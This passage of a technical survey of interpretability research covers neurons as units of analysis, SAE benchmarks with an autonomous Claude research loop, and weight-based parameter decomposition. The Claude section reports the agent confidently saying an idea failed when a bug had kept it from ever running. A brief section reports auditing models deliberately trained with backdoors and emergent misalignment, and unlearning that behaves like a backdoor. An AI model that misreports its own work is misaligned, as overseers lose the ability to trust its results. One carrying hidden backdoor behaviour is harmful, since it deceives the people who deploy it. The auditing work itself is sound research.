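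In Goodfire's defense, the router is part of the model. An expert neuron never processes tokens routed to other experts, so a description that holds for the tokens it receives may be enough. The finding is a bigger problem for extending Goodfire's results to dense models, which have no router.

testingthewaters make a broader argument about test data. One reason to study a network's internals is to anticipate behavior that nobody has seen yet, so an explanation has to hold on unfamiliar text. They suggest a simple comparison: does the explanation say more about what the model will do than the prompt does by itself? A description of the Colorado neuron adds little when the prompt is about Denver, since any reader could guess that the model might mention Colorado.

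The texts they suggest trying are meant to make that guess harder. Researchers could generate a random puzzle with hidden states, show the model a series of observations and ask it to predict the next one, so it can't rely on anything it memorized. They could also use glitch tokens, such as the string "solidgoldmagikarp", or the system prompts and constitutions that developers emphasize late in training.

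testingthewaters report no experiments of their own, so they have identified a gap in the evidence and not a failure of neurons. There is a precedent for the worry, though. Among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons, Shone and Dunlap list a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that explanations of neurons change with the dataset.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap started with a neuron's output vector, the fixed list of numbers it adds to the residual stream. If researchers can interpret this vector, they can ask what the neuron contributes without first finding a pattern in the texts that activate it.

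The logit lens, an older way to read such a vector, treats it as if it came from the last layer and converts it directly into scores for words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that this can go wrong because each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next step of the computation, and only the last layers have to match the model's vocabulary. Suppose the residual stream held two numbers and a late layer swapped them. A middle-layer neuron that adds (1, 0) would end up contributing (0, 1), but the logit lens would still use (1, 0) and show the wrong words.

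Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced in July. To build it, researchers calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer would alter the final residual stream, at the same position and at every later one. They average the result over about a thousand prompts, which gives a matrix *J* for that layer. The word scores for a neuron with output vector *w* are then

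scores = *U* × *J* × *w*,

where *U* is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final sum into scores for the next word. In the two-number example, *J* would contain the swap, so the scores would come out right.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the J-lens. Their improved version works mainly by discarding the groups of activations that give poor readings.

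**Two concepts at once.** Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that pushed the model toward one concept when its activation is positive and toward an unrelated one when it is negative would still contribute only one at a time. The neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel also meets this criterion, although it fires on very different texts. The result is more helpful to researchers who want to know what a neuron is doing on a given occasion than to those who want to predict when it will fire.

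It is also uncertain whether a vector has only one meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, depending on the strength at which it is applied. He also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task, but toward an unrelated task when added together. A neuron's vector enters the residual stream at many strengths, alongside the vectors of thousands of other neurons, and the J-lens measures only the effect of small changes. Hewitt showed that such vectors exist, but he trained them to behave this way, and it is still unknown how often ordinary neurons have them.

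**Moving outputs between layers.** The second objection that Shone and Dunlap examined is that layers may represent the same concept in different ways. Two neurons in different layers could then add "John" along unrelated directions, and a researcher comparing their vectors would not notice that both add it. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

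This can be reconciled with the reason for using a J-lens if most layers share one set of directions and the last few convert them into the directions for words, but that is only one possible explanation.

**Recalling facts.** Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Earlier work had also found that facts are spread over many neurons, which had been a reason to think individual neurons would be no help. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled facts through several interpretable paths. So a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable. inneratom-ai's counts are compatible with models containing a great many small, interpretable contributions.

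### Detecting, steering and auditing with neurons

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap asked whether neurons are useful for safety work. They described a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds its output vector only when the context makes it fire. Researchers can therefore use its firing to detect a kind of text and its output vector to steer the model, without first training anything or collecting labeled examples.

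To find the right neurons, they used a Claude agent, or in some cases a simple similarity search, which looked at the passages that activate each neuron most, its automated description and its J-lens readings. The agent searched for good examples of a unit that people had already chosen. Its choices were easy to check, because researchers can test whether a neuron picked to detect harmful text flags such text.

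At spotting harmful text, the neurons generally beat searches by keyword or by similarity, but classifiers that had learned from labeled examples usually beat the neurons. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods did. For a developer with plenty of labeled examples, a classifier is probably still the better choice. Neurons look more useful against a new kind of misuse that nobody has collected examples of yet.

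Goodfire's headline percentages don't show whether neurons are better than rival units, but these comparisons provide some evidence. So far, neurons are competitive for steering and need less setup. However, good steering is weak evidence that the neuron is the model's real unit, since Hewitt's artificial vectors also steer well.

Neurons also make it easier to compare two versions of a model. Finetuning, or further training on a smaller set of data, changes a neuron's weights but not its position, so researchers can compare the same neuron before and after. Shone and Dunlap did this with models deliberately trained to have known faults. Some had backdoors, behaviors that appear only after a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow bad behavior makes a model behave badly more widely, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another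 model's seemingly unrelated outputs. They found that finetuning mostly reused functions the neurons already had, and that the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors.

They also examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, which is called unlearning. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. When unlearning generalized, it seemed to work like a backdoor, with hazardous questions triggering a mechanism that lowers the model's accuracy. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

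### Transluce's descriptions and circuits

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had returned to studying neurons well before Goodfire did. In 2024 it published automated descriptions of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including the description of the "John" neuron, which doesn't mention John. Sarah Schwettmann, who had worked on the FIND and MAIA agents at MIT, and three colleagues then tested whether neurons could also serve as the parts of circuits.

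Researchers had generally preferred to build circuits from SAE features, expecting a circuit made of neurons to need far more parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons were as sparse as those made of SAE features. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to an output and kept the neurons that contributed most. About 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement, such as whether the model writes "runs" or "run". They also traced a circuit for two-step questions, in which the model has to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital.

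A circuit of 100 neurons is enough for grammatical agreement because it has to account only for the choice between a singular and a plural verb. inneratom-ai needed 286,000 neurons for a single token in a large Gemma 3 model, since those neurons had to preserve everything that goes into the prediction, including the topic, the language and the style. A researcher can therefore get a small, readable circuit by asking a narrow enough question, but many such circuits might not explain the whole model, even together.

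Agreement and state capitals are also simple tasks with short answers, so results on them give little evidence about how well the method would work on behavior that takes many steps, such as planning or deception.

If neuron circuits hold up on harder tasks, they could save a lot of work. J Bostock, replying to Africa (2026) in *David Africa's Shortform*, pointed out that researchers could trace circuits in the original network without first training transcoders, which are substitutes for its blocks of neurons.

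The evidence from image networks is less favorable to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the image classifier AlexNet. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. AlexNet dates from 2012 and is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could blame its architecture, as he did for InceptionV1. Testing that explanation would require repeating the comparison on a modern network.

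### The public criticism and Cammarata's reply

Critics began responding to Cammarata's essay before any of the technical work on language models came out. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected.

Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. The first complaint was fair at the time, because the essay was a self-described working hypothesis with preliminary audits. It is weaker now that Tigges and colleagues have published their tests. The second complaint still applies, because a list of accurate neuron descriptions is only a starting point for explaining what a model does.

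Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. He also wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because a researcher may know that one neuron adds "John" without knowing how the model weighted that neuron against hundreds of thousands of others.

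Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. In December 2025, he and seven colleagues had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress with experiments. By that standard, Shone and Dunlap's results on detection and steering matter more than the percentage of neurons that have one function. Those results were good but did not beat trained tools overall.

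Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news was good but not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. That concession matters because inneratom-ai's counts and Shone and Dunlap's work on facts both point to large combinations. He also said he wanted to give some hope to AI safety researchers, who have had little of it.

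### What counts as one job

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* helps explain why people can disagree about the same neuron. Researchers call a unit monosemantic if it has a single meaning, but they use several criteria to decide. The unit might fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play a single causal role, or be impossible to split into smaller components. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, the "John" neuron plays a single causal role but doesn't fire on a coherent set of inputs.

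People can also omit the criterion when they restate a result. Africa's summary of the essay, which he warned might contain mistakes, says that about 90% of neurons have one main job, but Cammarata's team counted poles, not neurons. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, 81% of neurons would have two clean poles.

Software made it easy to repeat Goodfire's experiment on 23 models, and Shone and Dunlap could use an agent to search through neurons. But people decided that a 2.9% rise in loss was small enough to ignore, and that a neuron should be judged by what it adds at one moment. More runs of the same experiments can't settle whether those were good choices. Before inneratom-ai can count anything in their labeling study, they will have to make a similar decision about whether a neuron that fires on the *Titanic* and on steam engines has one function or two.

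## Sparse-autoencoder features: an agent improves the extractor on synthetic data

Researchers don't have to decide what counts as one function if they build the object of study themselves. The MIT team behind FIND wrote small functions with known rules to stand in for neurons. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides an artificial model with 16,384 known features, so anyone can train an SAE on the model's activations and check how well it recovers those features.

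In March 2026 David Chanin, a researcher at University College London, set a Claude agent to work on this benchmark. The agent worked on the extractor, the program that finds the units, whereas Goodfire's agents had described units that the network's design already defined.

### An artificial model with known features

SynthSAEBench contains no neural network. It is a program that produces lists of 768 numbers resembling a language model's activations. Each feature is a fixed direction in this 768-dimensional space. To make one list, the program picks which features are present, gives each a strength, and adds them up:

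activations = *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*,

where *d*₁ is the direction of the first feature, *c*₁ is its strength (zero if the feature is absent) and *b* is a constant. On average, 34 features are present at once.

The model has 21 times as many features as dimensions, so their directions have to overlap, as they would under the superposition hypothesis. Researchers measure overlap by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. The average feature has a similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in a real model the size of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

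They also added difficulties that they expect SAEs to meet in real models. The most common feature is present in 40% of the lists and the rarest in about one in 2,000. Some features tend to appear together. The data also has 128 family trees, which contain 10,880 of the features. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" requires "dog" and "dog" requires "animal". Siblings can't be present together, just as one animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

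The recommended SAE has 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think SAEs for real language models always have too few. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU.

### How the benchmark scores an SAE

The F1 score measures whether the SAE's features fire at the right times. For each learned feature, the software finds the true feature with the most similar direction. Suppose that true feature is present in 100 lists, and the learned feature fires on 90 of them and on 30 others. Its precision, the share of its firings that are correct, is 90/120 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of real occurrences it catches, is 90/100 = 0.9. Then

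F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 1.35 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82.

The benchmark averages this over all the learned features.

The second score, MCC (mean correlation coefficient), measures how closely the SAE's learned directions match the true ones. Despite its name, it is an average of cosine similarities. The software pairs each learned direction with a different true one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. If the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the SAE has learned (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the pairs have similarities of 0.8 and 1, so the MCC is 0.9. An SAE that learned (0, 1) twice would score only 0.5, because one copy would be paired with (1, 0), and their similarity is 0.

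The best design that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. The probes they compared it with, simple classifiers that each learn one feature from the right answers, reached an F1 of 0.97. SAEs also do worse than probes on real language models.

Knowing the true features exposes errors that would be easy to miss on a real network. One design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, picks features one at a time and subtracts each from the activations before choosing the next. It rebuilt the activations better than any other design, but its features were poor. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features more tightly, its reconstructions got better while its F1 and MCC fell. An agent told to improve reconstruction on a real network could make the features worse undetected.

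### The research loop

In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) describes running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a server. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, which is now several generations old. A file called TASK.md set out the task and listed ideas to try. Chanin's only prompt was to follow the instructions in the file, and a plugin repeated the prompt each time Claude finished.

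Chanin calls each repetition a research sprint. In each sprint, Claude came up with an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and wrote a report. Chanin read what Claude was doing and edited the list of ideas, which Claude then used in the next sprint. He had also told Claude to read about related fields before starting.

F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. With occasional input from Chanin, it reached 0.97 within another day. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. An SAE with so few features probably can't get close to 1 on MCC. When Chanin trained 4,096 directions using the true feature strengths, so that only the directions had to be learned, he got about 0.87. Claude closed about two-thirds of the gap between 0.78 and 0.87.

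### Whose ideas they were

The improvements started from the Matryoshka SAE, which contains several SAEs nested like Russian dolls. It has to rebuild the activations from its first 128 features alone, and also from the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. This pushes common, general concepts into the early features. Chanin lists five changes that helped.

| Change | How it works | Where the idea came from |
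|---|---|---|
| Gradual tightening | Training starts with more active features per input than the target and slowly reduces the number | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Separating the nested levels | An inner level learns from its own errors and those of the full SAE, but not from the levels in between | An option in Chanin's code, which he hinted at in the task file |
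| Sorting by frequency | The SAE keeps reordering its features so that the most frequent ones are in the early levels | Chanin, with Claude writing the code |
| TERM loss | Training gives more weight to inputs that the SAE rebuilds badly | Claude, from a paper on finding rare concepts |
| LISTA encoder | The SAE corrects its first guess about which features are present | Claude, from a 2010 paper |

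Chanin already had three of the five ideas in mind or in his code, and he isn't sure Claude would have thought of them without help. He credits the LISTA encoder with a few percentage points and describes the gain from the TERM loss as very minor. Much of the rise from 0.88 to 0.97 therefore came from Claude testing and combining things Chanin already had available but had not combined himself, which is useful but different from coming up with the ideas.

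Claude took the TERM loss from a paper that had used it to find rare concepts and had not proposed it as a general improvement to SAEs. With the setting Claude chose, an input whose error is 100 points higher than another's counts about 22% more in training.

### How the LISTA encoder works

An ordinary SAE detects features in one step, by comparing the activations with a direction for each feature and keeping the best matches. This can go wrong when features overlap, because an absent feature can score well by resembling one that is present.

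Suppose an SAE has learned the directions (1, 0, 0) for "dog", (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "wolf" and (0, 0, 1) for "snow", and it can keep two features per input. The activations are (10, 0, 5), which is a dog at strength 10 in snow at strength 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, this SAE uses the same directions to detect features and to rebuild the activations. With the LISTA encoder, it would work like this:

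1. It scores each feature against the activations, which gives 10 for dog, 6 for wolf and 5 for snow. It keeps dog and wolf, which is a mistake.
2. It rebuilds the activations from those two features, getting 10 × (1, 0, 0) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (13.6, 4.8, 0).
3. It subtracts this from the real activations, which leaves (−3.6, −4.8, 5).
4. It scores each feature against what is left, which gives −3.6 for dog, −6 for wolf and 5 for snow.
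5. It adds 0.3 times these numbers to the first scores. Dog is now at 8.92, wolf at 4.2 and snow at 6.5.
6. It keeps the top two again, which are now dog and snow.

A classical method called ISTA repeats corrections of this kind until the answer stops changing. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained a network, LISTA, to approximate that answer in far fewer steps. They trained only the part that chooses the features. Claude trained that part and the dictionary together, which Chanin hadn't expected to work, and found that a single correction gave the best results.

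The SAE reconstructed the activations better but matched the true features less well when it used more than three corrections, or when the multiplier was learned instead of fixed at 0.3. Matching Pursuit SAEs had failed in the same way.

Chanin had never heard of LISTA. He thought the idea was brilliant but probably obvious to someone who knew both SAEs and the older methods. A commenter on his post replied that SAE researchers knew of such algorithms in 2024, and that the commenter's own team had used a relative of ISTA. Claude found an existing technique that Chanin's part of the field had neglected and made it work.

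*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which Chanin co-wrote, gives a better explanation of why a second step should help. It studies data made by adding up features that are either on or off, plus noise. It proves that if two features partly overlap, no encoder that makes a single comparison per feature can calculate the exact probability that each is present. In the example, the evidence for "wolf" depends on how much of it "dog" already explains, which varies from one input to the next.

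### Bugs and early favorites

In one sprint, a bug kept Claude's code from testing the intended idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. When Chanin told it to check whether the code was actually running, Claude found the bug and repeated the sprint.

Goodfire's agents had mistaken bugs for discoveries. Wrongly rejecting an idea is the opposite error, and it may be harder to catch in a loop like Chanin's. A suspiciously high score attracts attention, and later sprints will build on it and may expose the problem. But an idea that Claude wrongly rejects is dropped unless someone reads the report and doubts the rejection.

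Claude also kept building on the first things that worked instead of trying very different ideas, so Chanin had to nudge it toward something new. He thinks this happened because Claude could see its earlier sprints, and he suggests hiding them or holding separate sessions to come up with ideas.

### Mixed results on language models

The changes worked on artificial data, but Chanin could not show that they helped on a real language model. The LISTA encoder seemed to break with the multiplier at 0.3, and with a smaller multiplier he couldn't tell any effect from noise. He thought sorting by frequency was almost certainly an improvement, but hadn't proved it.

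Part of the trouble was that SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models, gave Chanin conflicting results, with one measure rising as another fell. Properly evaluating a single change could also cost more than $1,000 in computing.

Two months later, Chanin concluded in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) that researchers should stop using two of the measures that had disagreed. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting some features removes a bias from a classifier. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether deleting features damages one classifier while leaving related ones alone. At some settings, both gave an SAE lower scores the longer it trained. Chanin also used SynthSAEBench to build a perfect SAE from the true features, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 SAEs he had trained.

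The disagreement in March was therefore not much evidence against Claude's changes, or for them. The audit's most reliable measure checks how well one or a few features can classify text, across 113 datasets. Even this measure had trouble distinguishing versions of the same SAE design, and Claude's changes produce versions of that kind.

Vafaii and colleagues have since had more success with the general approach. Their method, BeFOND, starts from a guess about which features are present and repeatedly corrects it, instead of using a trained encoder. It also has a learning rule meant to help with rare features. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, its largest version classified text from a single feature with 78.9% accuracy, against 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE. On RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can change one attribute of something without changing the others, it scored 0.827, against 0.748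 for the best ordinary SAE they trained for comparison. Both measures had very little noise in Chanin's audit, so the differences are probably real.

This result doesn't validate Claude's encoder, because BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns. Another method that makes repeated corrections scored 75.1% and 0.685 on the same two tests, worse than the ordinary SAEs. Vafaii and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which better inference on an existing dictionary wasn't enough to recover the features. Correcting the first guess seems to help on a real model if the dictionary is also good.

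### Another route to a higher score

In a comment on Chanin's post, Bart Bussmann, who led the development of Matryoshka SAEs, wrote that he had given the same task to a group of Claude agents two weeks earlier. They had found a different solution and reached an F1 of 0.989.

Their method, leave-one-out refinement, tests whether removing each active feature would make the reconstruction worse. In the example with the dog in the snow, the SAE's initial estimate included the dog and wolf features. Subtracting the dog feature's contribution from the activations leaves (0, 0, 5), on which the wolf feature scores 0. The wolf feature explains nothing that the dog feature doesn't, so the method deletes it. On the benchmark, the method deleted about a third of all active features.

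This method raises precision by removing false alarms, but unlike the LISTA encoder, it can't add the missing snow feature. The gain in precision may be why it worked so well, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that SAEs with more active features have better recall but worse precision. An SAE could keep too many features at first and then prune them.

Chanin had treated the probes' score of 0.97 as a ceiling, and 0.989 is above it. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the probes covered the 4,096 most common features and an SAE's score covers whichever features it matches. But a probe makes only one comparison per feature, so there was no reason to expect the probes' score to be the limit. Bussmann had not tested his agents' method on SAEBench.

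The task suited agents unusually well because it had a clear score and each experiment took about 20 minutes. Chanin doubted that Claude would have done as well training SAEs on language models and scoring them with SAEBench. Another commenter, who had been struggling to get good enough results from agents on more open-ended tasks, also thought this task's clear definition mattered.

### Climbing noise and fitting one model

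The commenter who knew the older algorithms also warned that many of the gains from automated research are probably noise. An agent can try far more ideas than a person, so some useless changes will look good by luck, and the agent will keep them. In the commenter's work with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code, a large early improvement came from randomness. Their team reported its main results on held-out data, which the search never used. In a similar experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the last "improvement" was a change to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

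Chanin agreed that this was probably happening in his experiment too. He thought such loops would still be worth running if 90% of their output was noise and the rest was insightful.

Lucky seeds can't explain most of the rise in F1, though. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each SAE design five times, most designs scored nearly the same every time, and a rise from 0.88 to 0.97 is much larger than that variation. More likely, some of the changes suit this one artificial model and would do less well on others. Testing on fresh data from SynthSAEBench wouldn't show this, because it all comes from the same 16,384 directions with the same frequencies and family trees. Researchers need artificial models that the agent has never seen for a real held-out test.

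Small changes to the artificial model can greatly affect how well a metric tracks SAE quality. In Chanin's audit, the correlation between SCR and true SAE quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variants of SynthSAEBench. Chanin planned to build a set of models with different properties, and a commenter suggested having a second Claude search for the ones on which the new methods fail.

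### What the benchmark takes for granted

Even a large set of such models would assume that activations are sums of feature directions, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote SynthSAEBench to generate them that way. An agent can find better ways to recover those features, but no score it gets could show that real networks aren't made of features.

An agent also couldn't discover that another unit works better, because the benchmark has no neurons and no weights to split into components. The benchmark generates random directions and then spreads them apart, so related features don't line up along a curve as they might in a real network. An agent can't ablate a feature to see whether it matters, because no later layer uses the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some real concepts may not be single directions and real networks may contain things nobody has thought to model.

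They defend the benchmark as a minimum standard. If an SAE fails even when the features exist by construction, they argue, it has "little hope" on a real language model. This is a good argument, and it settles part of an old dispute about why SAEs do badly on language models. The best SAE reached only 0.88 on data made entirely of neat directions, so SAEs must have faults of their own. Their defenders therefore can't attribute all of the poor results to language models not storing concepts as neat directions.

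Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training instead of the hypothesis about features. That doesn't follow, because both could be at fault. A test in which the hypothesis is true by design can't show whether it is true of language models.

They also point out that the benchmark reproduces patterns seen in real models, such as Matryoshka SAEs finding good features despite poor reconstructions. This is a reason to trust the benchmark's ranking of SAE designs. It is weaker evidence that features are the right unit of analysis, since a benchmark based on some other unit might reproduce the same patterns.

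Better extractors could still indirectly help answer the question about units. When a weak SAE finds poor features in a language model, the obvious explanation is that the SAE is at fault. If an SAE recovered nearly every feature from many different artificial models and then failed on a language model, there would be more reason to suspect that the language model isn't made of such features. The LISTA encoder's trouble with language models doesn't show this yet, because a multiplier tuned on one artificial model may be wrong for real activations.

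As a more direct test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest building artificial models based on different hypotheses, including manifolds, and seeing which ones make SAEs behave as they do on real networks. An agent could run that comparison, but it would compare only the hypotheses that someone had built into the models.

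## Parameter components: human criteria tested by adversarial ablation

Some researchers prefer to divide a network's weights rather than the activations that SAE features describe. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into thousands of parts using adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), a method they released in May. The core team works at Goodfire, so the company is backing two rival units of analysis, neurons and parameter components.

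The team wrote down four properties the parts should have and trained a program to find parts that have them. Much of the testing happens during this training, when an adversary removes parts the program has marked as unneeded, in whatever combination does the most damage. The adversary is an optimization procedure that adjusts numbers, not an agent that plans experiments.

### Why divide the weights

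Activation-based methods usually replace a piece of the network with something easier to read. A transcoder, for example, replaces a block of neurons with a wider layer trained to give similar outputs, possibly through a different computation. Someone who understands the wider layer still doesn't know which of the network's own weights to edit to change its behavior, or whether the explanation will hold on unfamiliar text.

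Parameter components avoid this problem because any combination of them is a set of weights that the original network could have had. The same method works on both attention heads and blocks of neurons, which has been difficult for activation-based methods.

Most weights in an ordinary network have no short description of their own, so researchers have to look for meaningful combinations of weights. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an automated pipeline in which a language model writes a short account of when a weight matters, and the pipeline checks the account on new data. In two ordinary models, 5–9% of weights were interpretable, compared with 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two weight-sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*,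 put the share at 12–31% for sparse models.

### The four criteria

Bushnaq and colleagues want components with these properties:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Any set that includes the needed components is enough to reproduce the output, whatever else it includes.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

A decomposition can easily satisfy some of these criteria without explaining anything. For example, the whole network treated as one component adds up to the weights and reproduces every output, but the simplicity criterion rules it out.

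A lookup table is a subtler way to cheat. For each text in the training data, someone could make up a component that produces the right output and mark it as needed only for that text. One leftover component would make the total come out right. Each text would then need only one component, and the outputs would be perfect, but the table could be built without looking inside the network. The requirement that any larger set of components also works rules this out, because switching on the components made up for other texts would spoil the output.

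That demand also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components is enough for a text about brackets and another is enough for a text about princesses, the two sets together should be enough for both. Without this guarantee, thousands of correct explanations of single outputs might not combine into an explanation of the model.

### The mathematics

A weight matrix is a grid of numbers that turns incoming activations into outgoing ones. VPD rewrites each matrix *W* as

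*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each product *uv*ᵀ is a rank-one subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with *v* and adds that multiple of *u* to the output. If *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and *u* is (2, 0), activations of (3, 4) have a dot product of 5 with *v*, so the subcomponent adds (10, 0). A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method handle computations in superposition.

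The remainder, Δ, is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the sum is exact by definition. A penalty on the size of Δ keeps it small. Researchers can group subcomponents from several matrices into full components, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely did, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents without grouping them.

A separate transformer, trained at the same time, gives every subcomponent a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each token. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay, and 0 means that removing any amount of it should make no difference. During training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by

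*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*,

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. If *g* is 1, *m* is always 1. If *g* is 0, *m* equals *r*, so any amount can go. If *g* is 0.4, at least 40% of the subcomponent remains. The remainder always has an importance of 0. Training then penalizes any difference between the altered model's predictions and the original's.

With only that penalty, the program could mark everything as needed and score perfectly. The importance-minimality loss prevents this by summing *g*ᵖ over all subcomponents and averaging over tokens. The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At *p* = 2, two subcomponents with an importance of 0.5 together add 0.5 to the sum, while one subcomponent with an importance of 1 adds 1. At *p* = 0.4, the two together add about 1.52, so splitting importance between them no longer lowers the loss.

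A rank-one subcomponent is simple but can still do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw some that seemed to do one job when the measurement along *v* was positive and another when it was negative. To discourage this, they added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens that need a subcomponent. For a fully important subcomponent needed on *n* tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to *n* × log₂(1 + *n*). Leaving out the constant factor, the penalty is 25.4 for one subcomponent needed on 8 tokens and 18.6 in total for two needed on 4 tokens each, so separating the jobs lowers the penalty.

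They arrived at this formula largely by trial and error, and they say that no general measure of a subcomponent's simplicity exists yet. Simplicity depends more on their judgment than the other three criteria do.

### From gradient estimates to an adversary

The first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output. It kept a fixed number of components with the highest estimates and trained them to reproduce the output by themselves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists its problems. Gradient estimates are often wrong. Researchers had to choose in advance how many components to keep, and the method worked only for a narrow range of these numbers. Every component was also as large as the whole network, so 1,000 components took as much memory as 1,000 networks.

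SPD, their replacement for APD, introduced the rank-one subcomponents and the causal importances. It removes random amounts of the subcomponents marked as unneeded and checks whether the output changes. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the small artificial networks they tried, including two where APD had been unmanageable, but on language models random removal missed serious flaws.

For example, suppose that on one input the needed part contributes 5 to the output, and two supposedly unneeded parts contribute +3 and −3. Removing both leaves the output at 5, so a test that removes everything supposedly unneeded at once shows no error. But removing only the −3 part changes the output to 8, a squared error of 9.

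SPD keeps a random fraction of each part, *r*₁ of the +3 and *r*₂ of the −3, so the squared error is 9 × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)². If the two fractions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, (*r*₁ − *r*₂)² averages 1/6, so the error averages 1.5. VPD's adversary uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly shifts the fractions in whichever direction raises the error. The adversary ends up keeping all of one part and none of the other, which gives an error of 9. Training can reduce this error only by marking the parts as needed or reshaping them so that they no longer cancel.

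With two parts, random removal would still expose the flaw. But a language model has tens of thousands of subcomponents, and random removal is unlikely to select the few combinations whose removal does the most harm. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, an adversary applied afterwards could make the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

An adversary can also be too strict. Under the superposition hypothesis, circuits that the network isn't using still add a little noise. If 100 unused circuits each add either 0.1 or −0.1 at random, the total is typically around 1. An adversary that removed only the negative ones would raise the total to about 5, even if the decomposition were correct. In evaluation, the adversary therefore must make the same removals for every text in a batch, which makes it hard to exploit noise in any single text. In training, it carries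 its settings over from one batch to the next and adjusts them three times per step.

### The language model and the remaining flaws

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and decomposed 24 of its weight matrices, all except the ones that convert between words and activations. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were used regularly. On average, 205 were needed for each token.

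| What remains in the model | Loss | Share of the original training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents after random partial removal | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

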